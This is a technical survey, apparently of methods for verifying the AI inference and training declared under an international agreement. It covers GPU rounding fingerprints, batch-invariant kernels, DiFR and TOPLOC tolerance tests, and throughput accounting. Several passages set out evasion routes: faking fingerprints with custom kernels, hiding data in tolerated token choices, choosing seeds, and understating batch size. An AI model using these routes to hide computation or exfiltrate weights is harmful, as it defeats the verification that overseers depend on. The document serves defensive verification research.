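The published matches are for inputs processed all at once, as in prefill. There are none for decode, where the batch size is easiest to detect. The emulator also doesn't cover mixture-of-experts models, which include most frontier models and send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. Cankaya inspected the code of one and found no arithmetic that his emulator lacks. However, the tokens in a batch determine how many go to each sub-network. They could therefore affect matrix shapes, and a verifier might need the whole batch to reproduce one answer.

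Training is even harder to verify because some common kernels for calculating gradients use atomic adds, so even the prover couldn't repeat its own run exactly. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) notes that earlier schemes, which compared the weights of two training runs and tolerated small differences, were open to forgery. It proposes that the trainer give the auditor extra information to remove the effects of different hardware. Training can also use kernels without atomic adds, which Cankaya says frontier developers already prefer because they make training more stable and easier to reproduce.

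### When different settings give the same bits

Two settings produce the same fingerprint whenever they lead to the same additions, in the same order, with the same rounding. This happens often enough to limit what a match proves.

The fingerprint shows which design of chip did the work, but it can't identify an individual chip. Cankaya ran a 7-billion-parameter model on seven Nvidia products, and the two versions of the A100 gave identical results. Two versions of the H100 also matched each other and the newer H200, which has more memory. The A40 gave different results from the A100, although both belong to Nvidia's Ampere generation. A prover could therefore have used an undeclared H200 in place of a declared H100 and still produced a match.

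Different chip designs can also produce identical results by coincidence. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran seven matrix multiplications in 32-bit arithmetic on an A100, an L40S and an H100. No multiplication gave the same bits on all three, but the A100 and H100 matched on three of the seven, and the H100 and L40S on two. In those cases the library happened to use the same kernel on both chips. When two chips' results differed, 88–99% of the numbers were different, so a full model with hundreds of multiplications is very unlikely to match by accident.

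Only some software updates change a model's intermediate results. Cankaya found differences of 1–5% between versions 11.8 and 12.1 of Nvidia's CUDA software, but none on an A100 between versions 12.8 and 12.9.

Batch size is the most important setting for finding hidden work, but it is also the one that rounding errors identify least reliably. In decode, neighbouring batch sizes such as 4 and 5 sometimes gave the same bits, although this became rarer as conversations got longer. In prefill, the differences between batch sizes disappeared above about 4,000 tokens. Cankaya cites an average prompt length of 5,400 tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, so rounding errors may not reveal the batch size for a large share of real prefill work.

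A kernel published by Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, shows how these gaps arise. An AI agent wrote the kernel, which handles attention in decode. It divides each conversation's stored data into parts, and the number of parts depends on the batch size. The following numbers come from working through its formula for long conversations:

| Conversations in the batch | Parts |
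|---|---|
| 1 | 64 |
| 8 | 9 |
| 16 | 5 |
| 32 | 3 |
| 33 to 65 | 2 |
| 66 or more | 1 |

From this operation alone, a verifier could easily tell a batch of 8 from one of 16, but not a batch of 70 from one of 100. Other operations in the same model might reveal the difference. The formula also uses the average conversation length, so a batch of 40 uses two parts if the conversations are long on average and one if they are shorter. For this kernel, the prover would have to record the lengths as well as the batch size.

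### How much of the output to keep

The text of an answer is poor evidence of its batch size, because tiny rounding errors rarely change which word scores highest. *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (Yashwanth, 2025) multiplied each of 10,000 random inputs both alone and in a batch of 16. The results differed slightly, but the highest-scoring choice never changed. The test covered only a single multiplication with random numbers, whereas errors build up in a full model.

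Thinking Machines Lab tested a full model, a version of Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters. The company asked it 1,000 times to describe the physicist Richard Feynman, with the model set to always choose the most probable token. The model produced 80 different answers, but all 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 responses gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". A verifier who kept only the first 100 tokens would have learned nothing about the batch size.

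Rounding differences can have large effects once they change the output text. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, found that changing the batch size, GPU count or GPU type can significantly change a model's responses, especially when the model reasons at length. According to Cooper and colleagues' summary of that work, accuracy on a mathematics contest varied by up to 9% across 12 settings.

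The model's internal numbers are better evidence. Even a few can reveal a coarse setting such as the number format. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues told four formats apart using only 20 log-probabilities, the scores a model gives to possible next words. The reduction order is harder to detect, and Cankaya suggests hashing all the numbers the last layer produces for the last token. Every earlier step can affect those numbers, so a 32-byte hash covers the entire computation.

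For the block of 256 GPUs in the earlier example, storing a hash for each of its 385,000 output tokens a second would take about 1.1 TB a day. Storing one hash per 600-token answer would take less than 2 GB a day, and is enough if the prover recorded its batch sizes correctly. The per-token hashes allow a search when some records are missing. Hashes don't show how far apart two results are, so a verifier that wants to tolerate small differences has to store some of the numbers themselves and apply a statistical test.

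### Whether a prover could fake the fingerprint

A tap at the edge of the cluster can record the answer's words, but the prover has to report the hash of the internal numbers. A dishonest prover could try to report the bits that the verifier expects instead of the ones its chips produced.

Suppose the prover declares a batch of 40 conversations but actually runs 50, ten of them secret. It could later recompute the 40 on their own and record the hash from that second run. But it must commit to its records before the verifier picks which to check, so it would have to recompute every batch. If it used the declared chips, it would do all the declared work twice to hide a quarter as much secret work. Recomputing only makes sense for a prover with undeclared chips elsewhere, and that prover could simply run the secret work on those chips.

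A method that needs less computation is to write a kernel that processes 50 conversations but adds the numbers in the order the standard software would use for 40. Kernels written by Yang and colleagues, who weren't studying cheating, suggest that this is possible. Their description of a multiplication specifies the order in which numbers are added but not how the output is divided into tiles, which affects only the speed. For larger multiplications, their kernels produced the same bits as cuBLAS at 56–93% of its speed. When they merged a multiplication with the operation after it, the pair ran at 95–168% of the speed of cuBLAS followed by a separate operation. A cheat would also need a matching kernel for attention, which Yang and colleagues describe in theory but didn't build.

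Matching bits are strong evidence that the declared model produced the declared answer, because the only known way to get them is to run the computation or imitate it exactly. They are weaker evidence of the batch size. Checking them would expose a company that secretly added work to a standard software package, but a government with skilled engineers could probably evade the check.

### Batch-invariant kernels

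An operator can also keep the bits from changing by using batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab's version uses the same kernel for all matrix shapes. For attention, it divides the stored tokens into parts of a fixed size instead of a fixed number of parts. A common kernel might divide 1,000 stored tokens into four parts of 250 when the batch is small and fewer parts when it is large. Thinking Machines Lab's always uses three parts of 256 and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

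The measured cost varies a lot:

- **Thinking Machines Lab** lost about 20% of the speed of matrix multiplication. In a test of the whole system, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. The company hadn't put much effort into making the kernels fast.
- **DeepSeek** built batch-invariant kernels for its V4 models. According to Cankaya, it claims minimal overhead, and negligible overhead in decode. This is the developer's own claim, but it comes from a company that runs models on a large scale.
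- **Bao and colleagues** found that 19 of 83 published kernels written by AI agents were not batch-invariant. They then added automatic checks to three such agents. The share of new kernels that passed rose from 67.6% to 91.9%, and the kernels kept 91.8% of their average speedup.

If the 256-GPU block slowed down as much as Thinking Machines Lab's system did, it would lose about 38% of its output, or $25,000 of the $67,000 a day estimated earlier. No operator would willingly accept that loss, but operators would have little reason to object if the slowdown were as small as DeepSeek claims.

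Cooper and colleagues also fix the order across different chips. Their kernels avoid tensor cores and use only basic operations that every recent Nvidia GPU rounds in the same way. All seven of their test multiplications gave identical bits on the A100, L40S and H100, and batch sizes up to 64 did not affect the decode kernels. A verifier could then use one type of chip to check another. The kernels ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, Yuan and colleagues' method for making results more consistent, but LayerCast is slower than normal inference. The kernels cover only the model's matrix multiplications outside attention.

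*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler, commercial design. Each request specifies one type of chip, the software and driver versions and the random seed, and the operator uses batch-invariant kernels. If someone disputes an answer, other machines repeat the request and compare their output with the original byte for byte.

These methods make re-execution easier by removing part of the fingerprint. Batch-invariant kernels leave no trace of the batch size, and Cooper and colleagues' kernels also remove most of the trace of the chip. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could instead require kernels whose results change with the batch size, so that a verifier can check that size. The prover would then have to keep accurate records of every pass, and the verifier would need a matching chip or an emulator that handles decode.

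Batch-invariant kernels look like the better choice for an agreement between rival states. They remove the trace of the batch size, but a sophisticated prover could probably fake that trace anyway. They also allow exact re-execution, which closes most of the hidden channel in the answers, the largest one left by the gateway design. The verifier would then have to look for hidden work in other ways, starting with how long the declared work should have taken.

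## Checking outputs that cannot be reproduced exactly

Exact re-execution only works if the verifier can reproduce everything that affected the rounding. It can't if the prover has lost its batch records, if the verifier only trusts a type of chip that rounds differently, or if the prover won't hand over a kernel it wrote itself. Even the original machine sometimes gives a different answer when it repeats a computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports that only 16 of 20 repeated inferences on a GPU, with the same model and input, matched the first run token for token.

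A verifier can instead measure how far the recorded output is from its own result and accept differences below a threshold. The threshold must be loose enough for honest provers to pass but strict enough to catch dishonest ones.

Most research on checking such outputs was meant for customers who want to know whether a cloud company is running the model they pay for. A typical way to cheat is to quantise the model, which means storing its numbers in fewer bits so that it costs less to run. Quantisation also matters for arms control, because a prover that declares a full model but runs a quantised one may finish early and have time for undeclared work.

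### Comparing sampled tokens

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The Gumbel-Max trick, a common way of choosing the next token, adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so anyone with the same seed can regenerate them.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, use this in a test called Token-DiFR:

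1. The prover records the prompt, the answer and the seed.
2. The verifier runs the prompt and answer through the declared model in one prefill pass, which gives it the scores at every position.
3. It regenerates the random numbers and finds the token it would have picked at each position.
4. It subtracts the recorded token's total from the total of its own pick.
5. It averages these gaps over many tokens, capping the largest, and compares the average with a threshold based on honest runs.

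The gap at one position is

gap = (*s*ᵥ + *T* × *g*ᵥ) − (*s*ᵣ + *T* × *g*ᵣ),

where *s* is a token's score, *g* is its random number and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the randomness counts. The letter *v* marks the verifier's pick and *r* the recorded token. If the verifier's pick has a total of 12.40 and the recorded token has 12.38, the gap is 0.02, which rounding could explain. A recorded token with a total of 9.40 leaves a gap of 3, which is much more suspicious.

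The verifier always uses the recorded tokens as context, so one early difference doesn't affect the rest of the comparison. Prefill also processes tokens about three to five times as fast as decode. The prover stores nothing extra per token.

Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, on 2,000 prompts with answers of up to 512 tokens. The honest runs used A100s and H200s, singly and in groups of four. The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three. A detection score of 1 means the test separates honest from dishonest batches perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The scores count only thresholds at which at most 1% of honest batches fail.

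| Tokens in the batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit key-value cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.792 | 0.537 | 0.499 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.587 | 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.498 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.930 | 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.498 |

The paper's headline score for 4-bit weights is above 0.999 at 300 tokens, but that is with no limit on false alarms. With false alarms limited to 1%, the score is 0.977. The test missed the temperature change entirely here, though it detected the change when the verifier's chips and software matched the prover's. This failure should matter little to a treaty verifier, because changing the temperature saves no computation.

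Tests that don't use the shared seed are easier to fool. One such test checks the average probability of the recorded tokens. Karvonen and colleagues defeated it by running a compressed model at a slightly lower temperature, which brought the average back to normal. Token-DiFR, which uses the seed, still detected the compressed model.

They also tested five companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B to the public, using about 500,000 tokens from each. They set the temperature to zero, so the software always picks the highest-scoring token and no seed is needed. Groq's answers were close to those of the uncompressed model, and Silicon Flow's resembled those of the 8-bit version it advertises. The other three companies' answers differed more, but two of those companies used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the difference.

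### Comparing activations

Tokens are a coarse signal. The 4-bit version of Qwen3-30B-A3B picked the same token as the verifier 93% of the time, so those tokens provided no evidence of cheating. Activations differ slightly at every token, so a verifier that compares activations needs far fewer tokens. However, the last layer of even a small model produces 4,096 numbers per token, or about 8 kB, so the prover has to compress them.

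Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, keep only the 128 largest values from the last layer, once every 32 tokens. Large values are the most reliable because rounding does the most damage to small ones, which often result from two nearly equal numbers cancelling out. The method has four steps:

1. The prover finds the 128 largest values and their positions.
2. It computes a polynomial that gives the right value at each position. Storing the values and positions directly would take 6 bytes for each pair, but the polynomial needs only 128 coefficients of 2 bytes. With 2 more bytes for decoding, the record takes up 258 bytes, or about 8 bytes per token.
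3. The verifier runs the finished text through the model in one prefill pass, finds its own 128 largest values and looks up the same positions in the polynomial.
4. It compares the exponents, which give each number's rough size. Where the exponents match, it also compares the remaining digits.

For models in bfloat16, a record fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. It also fails if the remaining digits differ by a mean of more than 10 units or a median of more than 8.

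Ong and colleagues tested three models, Llama 3.1 8B, INTELLECT-1 and Gemma 2 9B, on A100s and on RTX 4090s, which are gaming cards. They used 400 prompts with 512-token answers, and added Llama 3.1 70B when testing for model swaps.

| What the prover ran | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| The declared model, on different chips or attention software | at most 28 |
| The declared model, with a hidden instruction to praise tacos | at least 67 |
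| The declared model, with a hidden instruction to avoid mentioning poverty | at least 74 |
| A different model | at least 125 |

The method also detected bfloat16 passed off as 32-bit arithmetic, because the remaining digits differed widely. It made no errors in these tests. Creating the record took 0.26 milliseconds per token.

Subtler changes are harder to detect. Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, and Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC's single threshold fails to detect quantisation.

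Activation-DiFR, the second method from Karvonen and colleagues, compresses the activations differently. The prover and verifier use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix, and each multiply their own activations by it to get a short list of, for example, 8 numbers. The verifier then measures the distance between the two lists. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that such random compression roughly preserves distances. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the detection score for 4-bit weights was 0.985 after two tokens and 1.000 after four. For the 8-bit cache, the score took 16 tokens to reach 0.998.

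The next table shows how many bytes per token each method needed to detect the 8-bit cache almost perfectly (a score of 0.9999), with thresholds fitted to each case.

| Model and chips | Activation-DiFR | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, both sides using H200s | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, both sides using H200s | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, prover using A100s and verifier H200s | 30 | 54 |

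For the block of 256 GPUs, which produces 385,000 output tokens a second, Activation-DiFR's records would take about 12 GB a day if the chips match and 1 TB a day if they differ. The operator could store either amount. An exact hash for every token would also take about 1 TB a day, so the records take no less space than hashes when the chips differ.

### From single tokens to a verdict

A simplified version of Token-DiFR shows how weak evidence adds up. Suppose the verifier only counts tokens that differ from its own picks. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 2% differed in honest runs that split the model across four chips, and about 7% differed with 4-bit weights. One mismatch is weak evidence, since an honest prover produces one about every 50 tokens. But over 1,000 tokens, the honest prover averages about 20 mismatches and the compressed model about 70.

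If the verifier fails any batch with more than 40 mismatches, and the tokens are independent, the binomial distribution gives these error rates:

- An honest batch fails about once in 49,000 checks.
- A compressed batch passes about once in 24,000 checks.

Over 3,000 checks, an honest prover would still have a 6% chance of failing at least once. Longer batches would reduce that.

These rates depend heavily on what counts as honest. On a single A100, about 3% of tokens differed, and 3% of honest batches would fail the same test. With Hugging Face's inference software, about 5% of tokens differed, and about 90% of honest batches would fail. The problem remains when the test measures the gaps instead of counting mismatches, since the average gap was 0.06 for the honest Hugging Face runs and 0.05 for the 4-bit model. Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs out of their main results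 for this model because they considered the differences too large to treat as harmless noise.

That choice is reasonable for a customer, but rival states would have to negotiate it. A prover that insists on using a private kernel could argue for a loose threshold and then cheat within it. The two sides could measure the kernel's normal errors in the sealed facility, but the prover might have made the kernel noisy on purpose. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes measuring every run against an idealised full-precision calculation, so that no one chip's rounding counts as correct. The two sides would still have to agree on how much error to allow.

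Researchers can also overstate a test's accuracy by choosing the threshold and measuring the errors on the same data. The experiment in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) avoided this by setting the threshold on 15 questions, each answered three times, and testing it on another 15. The test accepted 44 of 45 honest reproductions and rejected 104 of 105 answers that should have failed. However, the 45 reproductions came from only 15 questions, one of which produced an error, so the true rate of false alarms could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 30%. An earlier version of the paper reported perfect separation, partly because the threshold was tuned on the test data. Ong and colleagues also based their thresholds on the results they reported, but the wide gap between 28 and 67 mismatches makes this less of a concern for the changes they tested.

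If a single failure isn't conclusive, the verifier has to check more records. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that when 1% of messages are bad, a verifier needs 460 random checks to be 99% sure of drawing at least one bad message, and 12,460 to be 99% sure of drawing at least 100.

Averaging over many answers can hide partial cheating. If a prover compressed the model for one answer in ten, the mismatch rate would rise only from 2% to 2.5%, and the verifier would need about 56,000 tokens to be as confident as in the example. This rise of half a percentage point is also much smaller than the differences between honest setups. Testing each answer separately is therefore better if the answers are several hundred tokens long.

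### Messages in the tolerated choices

A prover can hide messages in word choices that the verifier tolerates, which was the largest channel left by the gateway design. Rinberg and colleagues study this as a way to steal a model's weights. They don't try to guess the thief's code. Instead, they count the tokens the verifier would accept at each position. With *A* acceptable tokens, one position can carry at most log₂(*A*) bits:

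| Tokens the verifier would accept | Most bits the position can carry |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 |
| The whole vocabulary | about 16 |

Adding up the positions gives an upper limit for any scheme.

To decide which tokens to accept, the verifier estimates how likely it is that rounding alone would have led to each token with the given seed. This estimate gave the worst possible rating to about 0.1% of correctly chosen tokens, so the scheme includes a middle category. A token that fails the likelihood test but is among the model's eight highest-scoring tokens counts as suspicious and is assumed to carry 3 bits. Any other token that fails counts as dangerous.

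The tests used four models with 3 to 30 billion parameters and 500 prompts. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, less than 0.5% of the original capacity for stealing data remained. If a server sends out 1 TB a day, stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of one. 0.5% of 16 bits per token is 0.08 bits, close to the 0.1 bits in the gateway paper's estimate for a much larger site.

The paper gives two different false-positive rates for this result, 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in its list of contributions. If the verifier checked all 33 billion tokens that the 256-GPU block produces in a day, it would flag about 330 million at the higher rate and 3.3 million at the lower one. Either way, it couldn't investigate each flag and would have to look for patterns among them.

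The real leak may be smaller than the limit. In the experiments, rounding could change the choice for only about 2% of tokens. If each of those tokens had two options, the prover could send about 0.02 bits per token. But the prover might search for prompts that produce more of these tokens, and nobody knows how many it could find.

A well-controlled system also produces less variation between runs, which leaves less room for deviations to go unnoticed. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed, and the answers branched at about 5% of points. When they repeated this with Llama 3.1 8B on their own machine, the answers branched at 0.2% of points.

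This all assumes that the prover can't choose the seed. If it could, it might generate about 1,000 answers with different seeds and send the one that happens to encode the right ten bits, and every token would pass the test. The seed must therefore come from a source the prover doesn't control, such as a coin-flip protocol like the one in the gateway design. The limit also assumes complete logs, unpredictable checks and a trustworthy checking server. In the paper, a company is defending itself against an intruder, so it can be trusted to run that server honestly. When the operator is the suspect, the sealed facility has to take the server's place.

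### The price of tolerance and of exactness

Token-DiFR doesn't slow the prover down, but it leaves a channel for messages and a threshold to argue about. Exact reproduction removes both if the seed is fixed. Its main cost is speed, and several recent systems try to reduce it:

- *LLM-42* (2026) generates text in the usual way, then rechecks it in passes of a fixed size. If the results differ, it goes back and corrects the text.
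- *CoRun* (2026) pads the work so that its shape doesn't depend on other customers' requests. For three models, all 32 test prompts gave identical tokens and probabilities alone and in a batch of 32, but the answers were at most 8 tokens long.
- *Vosti* (2026) uses automated proofs to check that selected kernels give the same bits under different conditions. It reports speeds comparable to those of ordinary systems when most of the work is decode.

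If these results hold in large clusters, they strengthen the case for requiring exact reproduction of text that leaves the data centre. Tolerance remains useful for older records and for verifiers with neither a matching chip nor an emulator. Rinberg and colleagues also suggest a compromise in which the software breaks near-ties by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, so that the prover has fewer choices.

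Cryptographic proofs would not require a matching chip, but *Seal, Then Sample* reports that a single inference on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 took about 13.9 hours.

### What a pass leaves open

A matching activation record shows that the declared model processed the text, but not that it wrote the text. A prover could have a small model write the answer, then run that answer through the declared model in one fast prefill pass to create the record. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC can't detect this. Token-DiFR is harder to fool this way because the text must also match the tokens the declared model picks under the seed.

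Even then, a verifier can infer little from a pass about how long the work took. In speculative decoding, a small model proposes several tokens at a time and the large model checks them together. According to Karvonen and colleagues, this often makes generation two to three times as fast without changing the distribution of outputs. In versions that accept only the tokens the large model would have picked itself, the verifier can't tell from the answer that the prover used the technique. A prover could therefore claim to use ordinary decoding, finish in half the expected time and use the remaining time for something else.

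Passing the test also doesn't show what else was running. A test that tolerates the rounding differences between batch sizes can't distinguish an answer that shared its GPU with 40 other conversations from one that shared it with 50.

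## Throughput accounting: comparing declared work with what the hardware could do

A verifier who has confirmed that the declared answers are genuine still has to find out what else the chips were doing. Throughput accounting turns this into a subtraction. The verifier works out the least time in which the hardware could have done the verified work, and treats the remaining time as available for hidden work:

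hidden chip-hours ≤ total chip-hours − least chip-hours the verified work needed.

A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour, so the block of 256 GPUs has 6,144 chip-hours in a day. If the verified work needed at least 5,500, at most 644 remain, or about 27 GPUs running all day. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* uses the same reasoning to let the verifier conclude, after enough successful checks, that the prover had neither the time nor the free hardware for anything else.

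The total is fairly easy to establish. Baker and colleagues suggest electricity meters on the units that distribute power to the servers, with cameras and tamper-evident packaging to stop anyone from bypassing them. The verifier also must know how fast the chips are. A manufacturer might collude with the prover, so Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the chips with known ones, or taking some apart layer by layer and scanning them.

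The least time is harder to establish, because AI chips run at anywhere from below 1% to about 90% of their peak rate, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. One of the survey's proposals is to credit the prover with

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × MFU),

where MFU (model FLOP utilisation) is the share of the peak rate that goes into operations the model requires. The verifier deliberately assumes a high MFU. If it assumed a low one, a prover with better software would finish early and have the rest of the time free. But if it assumes too much, an honest prover can't explain what its chips did all day.

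Nobody seems to have published a test of this method on a working cluster, so the worked cases in this section are estimates. Cankaya gives the method two short paragraphs in his system overview and says that others are working on it. The overview also lists a piece called "Computational accounting", due "soon" as of June 2026. The piece involves filling a machine's memory with the verifier's data, and it doesn't appear to have come out yet.

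### The least time a job can take

For inference, the usual estimate is 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. For training, it is about 6. The extra 4 come from the backward pass, which calculates how to change the weights and how the error depends on each layer's input. Each calculation takes about as many operations as running the model forwards. The estimates leave out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text.

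A chip also has to fetch data from its memory and exchange data with other chips. It can do these things while it calculates, so the slowest of them sets the limit:

least time = the largest of
- operations ÷ arithmetic rate
- bytes read and written ÷ memory bandwidth
- bytes exchanged ÷ network bandwidth.

A single job takes at least as long as its most heavily used resource needs, but adding up these minimum times gives the prover too much credit if jobs can run side by side. Suppose job A needs six hours of arithmetic and one hour of memory traffic, and job B needs one hour of arithmetic and six of memory traffic. Each takes at least six hours alone, for a total of twelve. Together they need seven hours of arithmetic and seven of memory traffic, so they could in principle finish in seven hours if run side by side. A verifier who credited twelve hours could overlook up to five hours available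 for undeclared work. The verifier should instead total the time needed for each resource across all the jobs, then take the largest total.

### A training run that took three days too long

Suppose a prover declares that it trained a model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens, using 20,000 H100s. The job requires

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

An H100's peak rate in 16-bit arithmetic is about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so the cluster's is about 1.98 × 10¹⁹. Meta reported 38–43% MFU for its Llama 3 training runs on H100s, so 40% is realistic. At 40%, the run would take 8.8 days. The prover says it took 11.7 days, which implies an MFU of 30%.

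The prover's software may have been slow, or the run may have used only 8.8 days of computing time, leaving 2.9 days for something else. At the same 40% utilization, the cluster could have performed another 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in those 2.9 days, enough to train a model with 33 billion parameters on the same 10 trillion tokens.

The size of the gap depends on the speed that the verifier thinks was possible:

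| Highest MFU the verifier considers possible | Least time for the run | Share of the 11.7 days unaccounted for | Room for hidden work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 10.0 days | 14% | 1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 40% | 8.8 days | 25% | 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 50% | 7.0 days | 40% | 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 100% | 3.5 days | 70% | 14 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

No real training run reaches 100%, so the last row is safe but nearly useless. The 50% row is more realistic, because Baker and colleagues say training runs commonly reach about that level. A 25% gap is equivalent to 5,000 chips working in secret. If the prover kept this up for months, the hidden work would fall well within the survey's definition of large-scale use. To keep the gap below 1,000 chips, the verifier would have to know the attainable speed to within 5%, which means distinguishing an MFU of 38% from one of 40%.

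That will be difficult, partly because the prover has a plausible explanation for an MFU of 30%. Training software often saves memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them during the backward pass. If it recomputes all of them, the hardware performs about 8 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6, so a cluster that runs at 40% of its peak has an MFU of 30%. Recomputing should give the same bits, so a numerical fingerprint wouldn't show whether it happened. Baker and colleagues consider limiting how many operations the hardware may perform for each one that the model requires, but they expect a complete ban on recomputation to make training substantially less efficient.

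The hidden job may also use a faster number format than the declared one. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, derive a limit that allows for this:

hidden work ≤ (1 − *h*) × γ.

Here *h* is the declared work as a share of what the machine could do at its peak rate in the declared format, and γ is the peak rate in the hidden format divided by the peak rate in the declared one. The limit is in units of the machine's full capacity in the declared format. On an A100, 8-bit integer arithmetic has a peak of 624 trillion operations a second, twice that of 16-bit arithmetic. If declared 16-bit work takes up half the machine, the other half has room for (1 − 0.5) × 2 = 1 unit of hidden 8-bit work, which is as many operations as the whole machine could do in 16-bit. Kimpson and colleagues measured a smaller gap in practice, with 307.7 trillion operations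 a second in 8-bit and 246.9 trillion in 16-bit, a ratio of 1.25.

Counting chip-hours avoids part of this problem, because chip-hours don't depend on the number format. But the verifier still has to know which format the declared job used. On the A100, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic peaks at 19.5 trillion operations a second, a sixteenth of the 16-bit rate. A prover who declared a 32-bit job but ran it in 16-bit could therefore claim many times the chip-hours the job had used. However, number format is one of the easiest settings to identify from rounding errors.

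### An inference service with idle arithmetic

The gap is much larger in the inference example. The 208 decode GPUs in the 256-GPU block each produce about 1,850 tokens a second. If the model has about 37 billion active parameters, as DeepSeek's does, this takes 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second per GPU. An H100 can do about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second in 8-bit arithmetic, so the service uses only 7% of the peak. A verifier who counted only arithmetic could not account for the other 93% of the decode capacity.

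Much of it was never available to this job, because the GPU also needs time to read its memory and exchange data. The next table gives rough estimates based on DeepSeek's published design and average speeds, and on the H100's memory bandwidth. It assumes each user receives 21 tokens a second, so one pass through the model takes 48 milliseconds and serves 88 conversations per GPU. In each pass, the GPU reads about 22 GB of weights, plus about 0.35 GB of stored results for each conversation. It also sends about 10 MB per token to other GPUs, because the model's sub-networks are spread over the whole group.

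| Resource | Used by one GPU in one pass | Peak rate | Least time | Share of the 48 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 6.5 × 10¹² FLOP | 1.98 × 10¹⁵ per second | 3.3 ms | 7% |
| Memory | 53 GB | 3.35 TB per second | 16 ms | 33% |
| Network | 0.88 GB | 50 GB per second | 18 ms | 37% |

The network takes slightly longer than memory here, although people often say that memory bandwidth limits decode, and neither explains half of the 48 milliseconds. The rest could have innocent causes, since the speeds are averages that include quiet hours, memory and network links rarely reach their peak rates, and GPUs wait for one another. DeepSeek published these speeds to show how efficient its service was, but a verifier with only this table would still have to treat 63% of the time as unaccounted for.

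An honest decode service always leaves much of the hardware's arithmetic capacity unused, so a gap between the declared arithmetic and that capacity isn't evidence of hidden work. But a prover could use the spare capacity to run undeclared prompt processing or training alongside decode, because both need much more arithmetic for each byte they read.

A prover could secretly add tokens from other prompts to each pass of the same model. The weights are already in use, so the extra tokens need little additional memory traffic. If we count only arithmetic, each GPU has room for about 1,190 hidden tokens per pass, or 13 for every declared one. But every token also has to be sent to sub-networks on other GPUs, and the network connecting the GPUs has room for only about 150 more, fewer than two for every declared one. Counting network capacity lowers the limit on this kind of hidden work by nearly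 nine-tenths.

It doesn't address a small model that fits on one GPU, since such a model doesn't need the network. In this example, about 27 GB of each GPU's 80 GB of memory is free, which is enough to hold such a model. The verifier therefore has to account for memory as well as bandwidth, which it can do by making the prover fill the free memory with random data.

The prefill servers need different treatment because their chips don't process tokens that are already cached. The servers take in about 9,200 tokens per second per GPU, which would use 34% of the 8-bit peak if the chips processed every token. If half the tokens were cache hits, the true figure would be 17%, and crediting the prover for every token would double the time that the declared work appears to explain.

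### How batch size changes the account

Cankaya proposes simulating the prover's hardware using the batch size and other settings that re-execution confirms. The verifier can then calculate how heavily the job used the arithmetic units and memory, and compare the result with the number of tokens the job actually produced.

Batch size matters most, because the hardware reads the weights once per pass, however many conversations are in the batch. The next table applies the same estimates to three batch sizes.

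| Conversations per GPU | Least time for one pass | Least GPU-hours per billion tokens | Fastest possible speed for one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.4 ms | 257 | 135 tokens per second |
| 32 | 9.9 ms | 86 | 101 tokens per second |
| 88 | 17.6 ms | 55 | 57 tokens per second |

A cheating prover would therefore understate its batch size to make its work appear to need more GPU time. If it declares batches of 32, the block's 33 billion tokens a day account for at least 2,860 of the decode servers' 4,992 daily GPU-hours. If it actually used batches of 88, the same tokens needed only 1,840 GPU-hours. The false declaration would hide about 1,000 GPU-hours a day, equivalent to 42 GPUs running continuously.

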